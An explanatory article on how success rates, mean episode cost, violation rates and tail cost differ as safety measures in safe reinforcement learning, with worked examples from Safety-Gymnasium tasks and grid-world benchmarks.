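# Success rate as a safety measure in reinforcement learning

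## Goals, costs and budgets in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. For example, a robot may receive reward for reaching a target and cost for driving through a danger zone on the way. Researchers usually compare safe methods by average reward and average cost. Some also report a success rate, the percentage of attempts or of trained agents that did what the designers wanted. Whether a figure such as "100% success" measures safety depends on what counts as an attempt, what counts as success and whether cost affects the count.

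An episode is one attempt at the task, from its start until it terminates or reaches a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the episode cost is the sum of the cost signals. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions, so the same policy can act differently in the same situation.

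Subtracting cost from reward at a fixed rate and maximising the difference is the simplest way to combine the two signals, but it works badly in practice because nobody can tell in advance what level of safety a given rate will produce. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried it on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed that the field keep reward and cost separate and let the designer set a limit on cost directly.

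The standard form of that idea is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The constrained version adds costs and a limit on them. In the form that Ray and colleagues use, the agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d .$$

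Here π is the policy and τ is an episode produced by following it. The index t counts steps up to the last one, T, and r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average over an unlimited number of episodes. The cost budget d is the largest episode cost the designer allows. The problem is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average episode cost is at most d. The condition on the right is the mean-cost constraint.

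Many papers use a discounted version, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, for some γ just below one. Achiam and colleagues define their problem this way. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight it would have at the start. A method can therefore optimise a somewhat different quantity from the undiscounted sum that benchmark tables report as episode cost.

### How the main methods treat cost

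An unconstrained learner maximises return and ignores cost. The usual examples are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), two general-purpose methods that improve a policy in small steps. Safety benchmarks include them as baselines. If PPO stayed within the budget despite ignoring cost, the task would not test safety.

A Lagrangian method multiplies cost by a number λ, subtracts the result from reward, and adjusts λ during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint. After each batch of episodes, the method subtracts the budget from the measured mean cost and adds a small multiple of the difference to λ, which is never allowed to fall below zero. Suppose the budget is 25, the measured mean is 65 and the multiple is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.4, and every unit of cost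 cancels an extra 0.4 of reward. If mean cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the policy can take more risks. λ lags behind changes in behaviour, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillation and overshoot that make agents break the constraint during training to this update rule. They add terms that respond to the current gap between cost and budget and to its trend. The running robot of Achiam and colleagues shows the delay. Under a learned multiplier, its cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned how to run and cost climbed faster than the multiplier could follow. The multiplier also responds only to the mean, so single episodes can still go far above the budget.

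Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, uses recent episodes at every update to predict how a small change in the policy would alter return and cost. It picks the change with the highest predicted return that keeps predicted mean cost within the budget d, rather than slowly adjusting a penalty weight on cost. A trust region limits how far the action probabilities may move, which keeps the prediction roughly valid. When no permitted change would satisfy the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget, but the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. In their experiments, CPO held cost close to the limit.

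Ray and colleagues got a different result on 18 tasks, with three training runs each. CPO's excess over the budget averaged 59% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with under 3% for PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier. CPO kept 78% of unconstrained PPO's return, and the Lagrangian method kept 24%. Ray and colleagues left out the original CPO's learned predictor of failures, which adds a safety margin to the cost, and this may account for part of the gap. They attributed CPO's overshoot to approximation errors and inferred that their tasks were harder than those on which it had been tried before.

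A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how much cost will follow if the agent takes a given action now and then continues with its current policy. Training moves the estimate for each action closer to the cost incurred at that step plus the estimate for the next step. The method then penalises actions with high estimates during training or blocks them when the agent acts. A robot heading for a danger zone can therefore turn away before it incurs any cost. CPO and Lagrangian methods also estimate future cost, but they use the estimates to keep average cost within a limit rather than to screen single actions. Because a safety critic learns from experience, its estimates may be too low in situations the agent has rarely met, in which case the method neither penalises nor blocks unsafe actions.

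### The Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Most comparisons in this field use one family of simulated robot tasks. The original suite was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt on newer software and extended with more robots and tasks. Each environment's name combines the robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot, a simple vehicle that turns and drives on a plane. The Car robot has two separately driven wheels and is a little harder to control.

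In the Goal task, the robot has to drive to a marked spot. It earns reward as it gets closer, loses reward as it moves away and gets a bonus on arrival. Hazards and vases lie around the spot. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, but doing so incurs cost. Vases are small movable blocks that stand for fragile objects. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, level 1 has eight hazards, which incur cost, and one vase, which does not. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and both incur cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page specifies one cost for touching a vase and another for setting it moving. The level 2 arena is larger, at 4 by 4 units instead of 3 by 3, but it has more objects that incur cost per square unit, 1.25 compared with about 0.9 in level 1.

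The Button task replaces the marked spot with four buttons, one of which is the current target, and replaces the vases with gremlins, moving objects that the robot must not touch. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page lists four hazards and four gremlins at level 1, and eight hazards and six gremlins at level 2. Pressing the wrong button also incurs cost at both levels. In both Goal and Button, the simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot rely on a memorised route.

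The velocity tasks have no goal to reach. Six simulated bodies, including a four-legged ant, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, earn reward for moving forward fast and incur a cost of 1 at every step on which they exceed a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed that PPO reached after training without any constraint. An agent therefore has to give up some reward to avoid cost. Between versions of the suite, the hopper's limit roughly doubled, from 0.37 to 0.74, and the humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41, so costs from the older version are not comparable with costs from the newer one.

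Episodes in all these tasks last at most 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues regarded the cost budget as the designer's choice and set it to 25 for every task, and later benchmarks kept that value. Where each unsafe step costs exactly 1, as in Safety Gym and the velocity tasks, this budget allows the agent to be unsafe for 2.5% of a full-length episode. Hazard costs in Safety-Gymnasium grow as the robot nears the centre of the circle, according to its *Geom* page, so a cost of 25 on a Goal task is best read as an amount of exposure, which need not equal the number of unsafe steps.

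An episode continues after the robot reaches the target. In the Goal task, the simulator places a new goal somewhere else and leaves the hazards where they are. In the Button task, it picks another button. A robot that reaches one goal in 1,000 steps and a robot that reaches a dozen have both "reached the goal", and the suite does not define which of them has succeeded. Researchers who report a success rate on these tasks have therefore had to add their own rules, which differ.

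### Steps, episodes and training runs

A percentage in these experiments can refer to steps, episodes or training runs. An episode has up to 1,000 steps, whose costs add up to the episode cost. Researchers can run one trained policy for many episodes. Its network stays fixed, but its episode costs vary because the layout changes and the policy may pick actions at random. Researchers can also train the same method again from another random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. Each training run yields a different policy, sometimes a very different one.

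Five training runs with ten test episodes each produce up to 50,000 steps and 50 episode costs, but only five policies. "Unsafe in 2% of cases" could mean 1,000 unsafe steps spread over all the episodes, or one unsafe episode in 50. Testing each policy on a hundred more episodes would provide a great deal of information about those five policies, but very little about what a sixth training run would produce.

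Five runs is already toward the high end of normal practice. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task, as does *Benchmarks*, the results page of FSRL, another software library. Ji and colleagues report ten evaluation rounds over at least three seeds. The example script in *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of OmniSafe, a widely used collection of safe methods, lists five seeds.

These groups publish the mean return and mean episode cost for each method and task, often with a deviation after a ± sign. The figures below come from OmniSafe and were measured after ten million training steps with a budget of 25.

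| Task | Method | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 25.44 ± 5.43 | 55.72 ± 35.55 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 ± 6.95 | 25.80 ± 34.99 |
| | CPO | 20.46 ± 1.38 | 28.84 ± 7.76 |
| PointGoal2 | PPO | 25.49 ± 2.46 | 159.28 ± 87.13 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.98 ± 3.86 | 41.20 ± 61.03 |
| | CPO | 2.50 ± 1.25 | 40.84 ± 23.31 |
| PointButton1 | PPO | 27.03 ± 6.14 | 152.48 ± 80.39 |
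| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4.60 ± 4.73 | 20.80 ± 35.78 |
| | CPO | 4.04 ± 4.54 | 40.00 ± 4.52 |
| Ant velocity | PPO | 5977.73 ± 885.65 | 958.13 ± 134.50 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3261.87 ± 80.00 | 12.05 ± 6.57 |
| | CPO | 3098.54 ± 78.90 | 14.12 ± 3.41 |

Unconstrained PPO exceeds the cost budget on every task, and on the ant task it is over the speed limit almost all the time. The constrained methods lose a little under half of PPO's return on the ant task and keep the cost well below the budget of 25. On PointGoal2 they lose at least 90% of PPO's return and still exceed the budget.

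Ray and colleagues proposed comparing such results by ranking every agent that meets the budget above every agent that does not, whatever their returns. They also asked for a third figure, the average cost per step over all of training, because a robot that learns in the real world can cause damage while it learns. OmniSafe's table omits this figure and covers only the trained policies.

Under a strict reading of the ranking rule, PPO-Lagrangian fails on PointGoal1 because its mean cost exceeds the budget of 25 by 0.80. The deviation on that cost is 34.99, which is larger than the mean. Such a spread could come from policies that incur low costs in most episodes and very high costs in a few, or from training runs that produced policies with very different costs. We can't tell which from the deviation alone. The result also depends on the implementation. Ji and colleagues tested two others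 on PointGoal1 and reported costs of 1.50 times the budget for their own code and 0.77 times the budget for OpenAI's. In the table's units, these are about 38 and 19, so only OpenAI's implementation stayed within the budget.

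## What counts as a success

A success rate shows how often the robot reached a goal, which a reader cannot tell from a mean return of 12.96 on PointGoal1. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) argued for this measure in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To test how well trained agents cope with changed physics, such as a heavier robot or a longer pole, they replaced mean return with the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed a fixed goal. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, the goal was to balance the pole for at least 195 time steps. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that learn to move forward on legs, the goal was to walk 20 metres.

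Packer and colleagues pointed out that such a rate is easy to interpret and does not depend on reward shaping, which means changing the reward to help an agent learn. Two software versions of HalfCheetah may have different reward functions, so their returns can't be compared, but 20 metres is the same distance in both. The rate also allows comparisons between robots with different bodies. A heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, but success still means walking 20 metres.

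This independence also means that the success rate ignores cost. The reward for HalfCheetah and Hopper combined progress with penalties for electricity use and collisions, but those penalties don't count towards success. A robot that walks 20 metres smoothly and one that collides all the way both succeed. This mattered little in a study of generalisation, but it matters a great deal in safe reinforcement learning, where researchers who want a success rate to reflect safety have to include cost in the definition of success.

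### Four rates from the same episodes

Suppose a researcher tests a method on n episodes. Let Gᵢ be 1 if the agent reaches the goal in episode i, and 0 otherwise. Let Bᵢ be 1 if the cost of episode i is at most the budget d, and 0 otherwise. If the episodes come from m training runs, let Rⱼ be 1 if the policy from run j meets a stated standard, and 0 otherwise. These variables give four different success rates.

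| Measure | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} G_i$ | All test episodes |
| Within-budget rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} B_i$ | All test episodes |
| Safe success rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} G_i B_i$ | All test episodes |
| Run-level success rate | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} R_j$ | All training runs |

The safe success rate counts an episode only if the agent reaches the goal and stays within the cost budget, which is when the product GᵢBᵢ is 1. The goal rate also counts episodes that go over budget, and the within-budget rate also counts episodes in which the agent misses the goal. The violation rate is one minus the within-budget rate.

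The invented results below show how far the four can differ. They come from two training runs, A and B, with five test episodes each and a budget of 25.

| Run | Episode | Goal reached | Cost | Within budget | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 2 | Yes | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 3 | Yes | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 4 | Yes | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 5 | Yes | 30 | No | No |
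| B | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 7 | Yes | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 8 | No | 0 | Yes | No |
| B | 9 | Yes | 90 | No | No |
| B | 10 | Yes | 62 | No | No |

The agent reaches the goal in nine of ten episodes, so the goal rate is 90%. It stays within the budget in seven episodes, including episode 8, in which it incurs no cost but makes no progress toward the goal. The within-budget rate is therefore 70%. The agent does both in six episodes, so the safe success rate is 60%.

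The run-level success rate depends on the standard for passing. Suppose a policy passes if it reaches the goal in at least 80% of its episodes and has a mean cost of at most 25. Run A passes with a mean cost of 14 and run B fails with a mean cost of 35, so the rate is 50%. Without the cost condition, both runs pass and the rate is 100%, so a researcher could truthfully report "100% success" for a method that exceeded the cost budget in three episodes out of ten. If every episode has to be a safe success, neither run passes and the rate is 0%.

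Another measure is the share of successful episodes that were also safe. The agent reached the goal in nine episodes and stayed within the budget in six of them, which gives 67%. This share can be high even for an agent that rarely succeeds. An agent that reaches the goal only once in a hundred episodes scores 100% if it stays within the budget in that episode.

Both rates also depend on the budget. With a budget of zero, only episodes 1 and 8 comply, so the within-budget rate falls to 20% and the safe success rate to 10%. In tasks such as PointGoal1, where the agent can reach several goals in one episode, the researcher also has to choose how many make a success, or replace the yes-or-no measure with a count of the goals that the agent reaches safely.

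### When only the separate rates are available

Many papers publish a goal rate and a violation rate but never say how often both conditions held in the same episode. Write p for the goal rate, q for the within-budget rate and s for the safe success rate. If p and q come from the same episodes, then

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(p,\,q).$$

The upper limit holds because every safe success both reached the goal and stayed within the budget, so the share of safe successes cannot exceed p or q. The lower limit holds because a share 1 − p of episodes missed the goal and a share 1 − q broke the budget, so at most (1 − p) + (1 − q) did one or both. That leaves at least p + q − 1 for safe successes. When that number is negative, the lower limit is zero.

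If p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, then out of 100 episodes, 5 miss the goal and 10 exceed the budget. That leaves 85 safe successes if no episode does both, and 90 if every episode that misses the goal also exceeds the budget. The safe success rate is therefore between 85% and 90%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

If a robot's goal rate and violation rate are both 50%, its safe success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. One such robot might drive through hazards to reach the goal in half its episodes and stay at its starting point in the other half, so it would never succeed safely. Another might face easy layouts in half its episodes and reach the goal without hitting hazards, then hit hazards and miss the goal in the difficult ones, which would give it a safe success rate of 50%.

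Multiplying p by q gives 25% in this case and 85.5% in the previous one, but the product is correct only if reaching the goal and staying within the budget are statistically independent. They usually aren't when hazards lie on the way to the goal, because an agent that takes the direct route tends to both reach the goal and incur cost. This pushes the safe success rate towards its lower limit. In the ten invented episodes, for example, the limits are 60% and 70%, and the safe success rate is 60% because the only episode that missed the goal was within the budget.

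If p + q is at least 1, the gap between the limits is one minus the larger of p and q. When either rate is 100%, the gap closes and the safe success rate equals the other rate. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of entering an unsafe state separately, for a grid world and a driving task. Its own method had a violation probability of exactly zero, so the method's goal probability is also its safe success rate. The two older methods in the comparison, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities, so the published figures give only a range for their safe success rates.

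### Perfect return and no safe episodes

The two rates can also be as far apart as possible. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares nine methods on small grid tasks in which the agent must obey a safety rule with a required probability. On a task called ColourWorld, where that probability was 0.95, plain Q-learning, which has no safety mechanism, had a mean return of 1.000 and a safety probability of 0.000.

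ColourWorld is a 9 by 9 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay, but with a probability of 0.1 it slips and takes a different action at random. Entering a blue, pink or yellow goal zone gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Some cells contain bombs, and the safety rule is never to enter one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier version of the task, in which every cell outside the goal zones, including those with bombs, gives a reward of 0.

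Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the future reward for each action in each cell. After each move, it shifts the relevant estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted version of the highest estimate at the new cell. This spreads the value of the coloured zones backwards through the grid. Since entering a bomb cell neither reduces the reward nor ends the episode, value spreads through bomb cells just as it does through empty floor. Discounting also favours short routes. At a discount factor of 0.95 per step, one of the values in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, a four-step detour reduces the value of the goal by about 19%. Q-learning therefore favours the shortest route even if it crosses a bomb.

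Goodall and Belardinelli averaged their results over the last 100 episodes of each of ten training runs. Because the only reward is the 1 at the end, the mean return equals the goal rate. Their figures therefore mean that the agent reached a coloured zone in all 1,000 episodes, a goal rate of 100%, but entered a bomb cell on the way each time, so its safe success rate was 0%.

The other methods show that the task did not require this choice. The table gives some of the results, including the safe success rate, calculated from the two published rates.

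| Method on ColourWorld | Goal rate | Safety probability | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Q-learning with a penalty for violations | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| CPO | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| RECREG | 0.911 | 0.996 | 0.907 to 0.911 |
| Safe Exploration Mask | 0.894 | 0.090 | 0.000 to 0.090 |

Penalizing Q-learning for entering a bomb cell raised its safety probability from 0.000 to 0.998 and left its return at 1.000. A ranking by return would put the two versions of Q-learning level, and both above RECREG, which met the safety requirement but reached the goal less often. Safe Exploration Mask, which estimates how close the agent is to unsafe states and suppresses risky actions, reached the goal nearly as often as RECREG but succeeded safely in at most 9% of episodes.

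A policy can also satisfy the safety constraint without completing the task. On Bridge Crossing, a 20 by 20 grid with lava between the start and the goal, CPO had a safety probability of 0.982 against a required 0.95, but it never reached the goal and had a return of 0.000. Its within-budget rate was therefore 98%, and its safe success rate was zero.

A goal rate can hide safety violations if the agent can still reach the goal after one. In the Bridge Crossing task of *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), entering an unsafe state ends the episode with a reward of 0. An agent that falls into the lava cannot reach the goal, so every success is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's results on a second version of Bridge Crossing fit the same pattern. Plain Q-learning had a return and a safety probability of 0.986. The same learner, which crossed a bomb in every episode of ColourWorld,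 was nearly always safe here, probably because it would have lost the reward if it fell.

### Reaching the target and avoiding forbidden states

Robotics researchers often write both conditions into the task from the start. In a reach-avoid task, the agent succeeds if it reaches a target without entering a forbidden state, such as a collision. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define this formally. Let xₜ be the state at step t, 𝒯 the set of target states and ℱ the set of forbidden states. Let T be the first step at which the agent is in 𝒯. The episode is a success if

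$$T<\infty \quad\text{and}\quad x_t\notin\mathcal{F}\ \text{ for every } t=0,1,\dots,T.$$

Pan and colleagues' definition is a safe success rate with a budget of zero, except that it ignores anything that happens after step T, which matters if the episode continues. In Goodall and Belardinelli's Mini Pacman task, the agent earns its reward by collecting a piece of food and must avoid a ghost for the whole episode. Plain Q-learning collected the food in 98.9% of episodes but avoided the ghost throughout in only 39.6%. If the ghost caught the agent after it had eaten, Pan and colleagues' definition would count the episode as a success, while the task's safety rule would count it as a violation.

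*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) uses a stricter definition of success for simulated robot arms. Each episode lasts up to 125 steps, or five seconds of simulated time. The arm starts in a random pose and must bring its tip to a target a centimetre or two in radius while avoiding a spherical obstacle and its own links. An episode counts as "target reached" only if the tip reaches the target at least once and the arm collides with nothing at any point in the episode, even after arrival.

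As a baseline, Weihing and Eivazi took an agent that had learned to reach targets in empty space and added an obstacle. The agent reached the target in 86.6% of episodes and hit the obstacle in 10.3%. They count an episode as a success only if it has no collision, so 86.6% is already the safe success rate, and subtracting the 10.3% from it would count the collisions twice. The remaining 3.1% of episodes ended in other ways, such as the arm hitting itself or running out of time.

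Their best agent trained with obstacles reached the target in 86.8% of episodes, almost the same share, but hit the obstacle in only 4.8% and itself in 2.7%. These figures are for a UR5e, an industrial arm, and an obstacle with a radius of 10 cm. In a separate comparison, the success rate of an agent trained without obstacles fell from 84.4% when the radius was 2.5 cm to 75.8% at 10 cm and 60.3% at 30 cm. For agents trained with an obstacle of the same size as in the test, the rate fell only from 88.0% at 2.5 cm to 78.1% at 30 cm. A reach-avoid rate therefore needs to be reported with a description of the obstacle.

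A success rate also needs a definition of reaching the target. Weihing and Eivazi compared agents that set an arm's joint angles directly with agents that adjusted the current angles by small amounts. Without an obstacle, the two kinds of agent reached the target in 96.5% and 96.4% of episodes. But the agents that set angles directly jittered. On average, they spent 41.5 steps of an episode inside the target and left it 21.7 times, while the others stayed for 99.1 steps and hardly ever left. The success rates don't show this difference because a single touch counts as a success.

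A reach-avoid rate also shows whether a method that uses little effort completes the task safely. Pan and colleagues looked for policies that reach the target safely with at least a chosen probability and use as little effort as possible. In their experiments, "cost" means effort, such as how hard a robot pushes its motors, and the forbidden states represent harm. On a version of PointGoal, they compared their method with Sauté and CPPO, which both enforce a strict limit on cost. Average cost was 61.53 for their method, 73.58 for Sauté, 97.42 for CPPO and 132.57 for RESPO. They found that Sauté and CPPO often kept cost low by staying in safe places and not completing the task.

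Their figures make it possible to work out how often. Sauté's average cost was 60.97 in successful episodes and 81.77 in failed ones. If x is the share of successful episodes, then

$$60.97\,x+81.77\,(1-x)=73.58,$$

which gives x ≈ 0.39. The same calculation gives 79% for Pan and colleagues' own method, close to the reach rate of 78.49% that they report, and 80% for RESPO. Dividing average cost by success rate then changes the order. Sauté needed about 187 units of cost for each success and RESPO about 165, although Sauté's average cost was little more than half of RESPO's. The comparison is somewhat hard on Sauté, since Pan and colleagues set the budget for the competing methods to the cost that their own method had achieved.

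Their method can fail in the same way. Its training objective includes the required success probability, and when they set this to zero for the hopper robot, the robot stayed almost still, with minimal cost and a very low reach rate. Settings from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high reach rates at moderate cost. When Weihing and Eivazi added a large penalty for joint acceleration, their robot arm learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode before more penalties could accumulate.

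## Why mean reward and mean cost do not determine how often an agent succeeds safely

Most benchmark tables report only a mean return and a mean episode cost. Neither number determines the safe success rate, because different sets of episodes can have the same average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the usual budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The table compares this policy, A, with two others.

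| Policy | Episode costs | Mean cost | Within-budget rate | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 10 | 90% | 100 |
| B | 0 in 20%, 30 in 80% | 24 | 20% | 30 |
| C | 0 in 95%, 600 in 5% | 30 | 95% | 300 |

The last figure for C is 300 because half of its worst tenth of episodes cost 600 and the other half cost nothing.

A different policy ranks first on each measure. A has the lowest mean cost, C stays within the budget most often, and B has the mildest bad episodes. Suppose all three reach the goal in every episode and earn the same return, so that their safe success rates equal their within-budget rates. A researcher who applies the mean-cost constraint will accept B, which succeeds safely in 20% of episodes, and reject C, which does so in 95%. Rejecting C may still be right, because the cost in its rare failures is 24 times the budget.

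C narrowly fails the constraint. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, point out that a policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes and cost L in the rest meets a mean-cost budget of d whenever 0.05L is at most d. With d = 25, L can be as high as 500.

Mean return also does not determine how often an agent succeeds. Two policies can both have a mean return of 12 if one earns 12 in every episode and the other earns 24 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest. If success requires a return of at least 10, the first policy always succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. If success requires at least 20, the first never succeeds and the second still succeeds half the time.

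### What a mean cost guarantees

A limit on mean cost does rule out some patterns. Let X be the episode cost, which is never negative. If a share p of episodes cost at least kd, those episodes alone add at least p·kd to the mean. When the mean is at most d, it follows that

$$P(X\ge kd)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{kd}\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}.$$

If costs are nonnegative and the mean cost is within the budget, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1/k of episodes can cost k times the budget or more. With a budget of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 250 or more. At k = 1 the bound is 100%, so it does not limit how many episodes exceed the budget.

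If every unsafe step costs exactly 1, meeting a mean-cost budget of 25 guarantees a within-budget rate of just under 4%. An episode over budget costs at least 26, so at most 25/26 of episodes, about 96.2%, can be over. This guarantee can't be improved much, because a policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and nothing in the other 4% has a mean cost of 24.96, which satisfies the constraint.

To guarantee a violation rate of at most δ from the mean alone, the designer has to lower the limit on the mean to δd:

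$$P(X>d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{d}\;\le\;\delta .$$

With a cost budget of d = 25, guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 10% from mean cost alone requires a mean of at most 2.5, and guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires a mean of at most 0.25. These limits exclude many acceptable policies. Policy A, for example, exceeds the budget in exactly 10% of episodes, but its mean cost is 10, four times the limit of 2.5.

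When the budget is zero, any unsafe step is a violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to define a cost function. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total cost must be at most zero. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.1, these costs are 0.9999 and −0.0001, so the agent may average at most 0.1 unsafe steps per episode.

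This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, especially when an unsafe episode contains many unsafe steps. If a robot takes 20 unsafe steps to cross a hazard, a limit of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode on average allows it to cross in only one episode out of 200, even if the designer would accept one in ten. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports that policies trained under this kind of bound were safe significantly more often than required in experiments.

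Mean cost equals the violation rate when an agent can incur a cost of 1 at most once per episode, so a mean cost of 0.05 means a violation in 5% of episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this case, in which the agent can never return to safety after a violation and incurs the cost only once. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a robot can incur cost repeatedly in one episode because it can stay in a hazard, or leave and enter another.

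### Tail cost

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), or tail cost, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du .$$

For policy C, q(u) is 0 up to u = 0.95 and 600 above it. At α = 0.1 the integral is 0.05 × 600 = 30, and dividing by 0.1 gives 300. With 100 test episodes, Tetteh and Fleming average the ten highest costs. Notation varies between papers, and Hou and colleagues write 95% to mean the worst 5% of episodes.

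Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its tail cost at the 10% level is at most d. Such a policy has a violation rate below 10%. If 10% or more of its episodes broke the budget, every episode in the worst 10% would cost more than d, and so would their average, which contradicts tail safety. A tail-safe policy tested on 100 episodes therefore has at most nine violations. It also satisfies the mean-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes cannot be lower than the average cost of all episodes.

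A limit on the violation rate restricts how often the agent exceeds the budget, but not by how much. For example, Policy C exceeds the budget in only 5% of episodes, but its tail cost is 12 times the budget.

Tail cost at the 10% level is at most ten times the mean cost, because the total cost of the worst tenth of episodes cannot exceed the total cost of all episodes. A and C reach this maximum because all their cost falls in the worst tenth. For B, whose cost is spread over most episodes, tail cost is only 1.25 times the mean.

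### Which constraint controls which rate

Researchers can also write the limit on harm in other ways. The table lists the main formulations from the survey by Wachi and colleagues and adds a chance constraint on total episode cost, which *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies. The table omits discounting.

| Constraint | Requirement | Rate it controls |
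|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | Mean episode cost is at most d | None |
| Expected per-step cost | Mean cost at each time step is at most that step's limit | None |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most δ | Within-budget rate for a budget of zero, at least 1 − δ |
| Chance constraint on episode cost | Probability that episode cost is at most d is at least 1 − δ | Within-budget rate, at least 1 − δ |
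| Almost-sure cumulative cost | Episode cost is at most d with probability 1 | Within-budget rate, 100% |
| Almost-sure per-step cost | Cost at each step is within that step's limit with probability 1 | Share of steps within their limits, 100% |

None of these constraints concerns the goal, so a robot that never leaves its starting point can satisfy even the almost-sure ones.

An agent can stay within a fixed limit at every step and still exceed the episode budget, because small costs add up. But if the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget, an agent that respects every step's limit also stays within the budget. Wachi and colleagues use this to turn almost-sure cumulative constraints into per-step ones. They note that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually make an agent safer but reduce its reward. In their catalogue of methods, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and most other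 widely used algorithms constrain expected cumulative cost.

Expected cost is popular partly because it is easier to work with. It depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, regardless of which episodes those actions occur in. As Lu and Yi explain, the probability of exceeding the budget depends on how costs add up within an episode, and the set of policies that satisfy a chance constraint is generally not convex, which makes it hard to search. For each state, time step and remaining budget, their method computes the probability of eventually exceeding the budget from the corresponding probabilities one step later. It rounds the budget down and each cost up, so its errors overestimate this probability.

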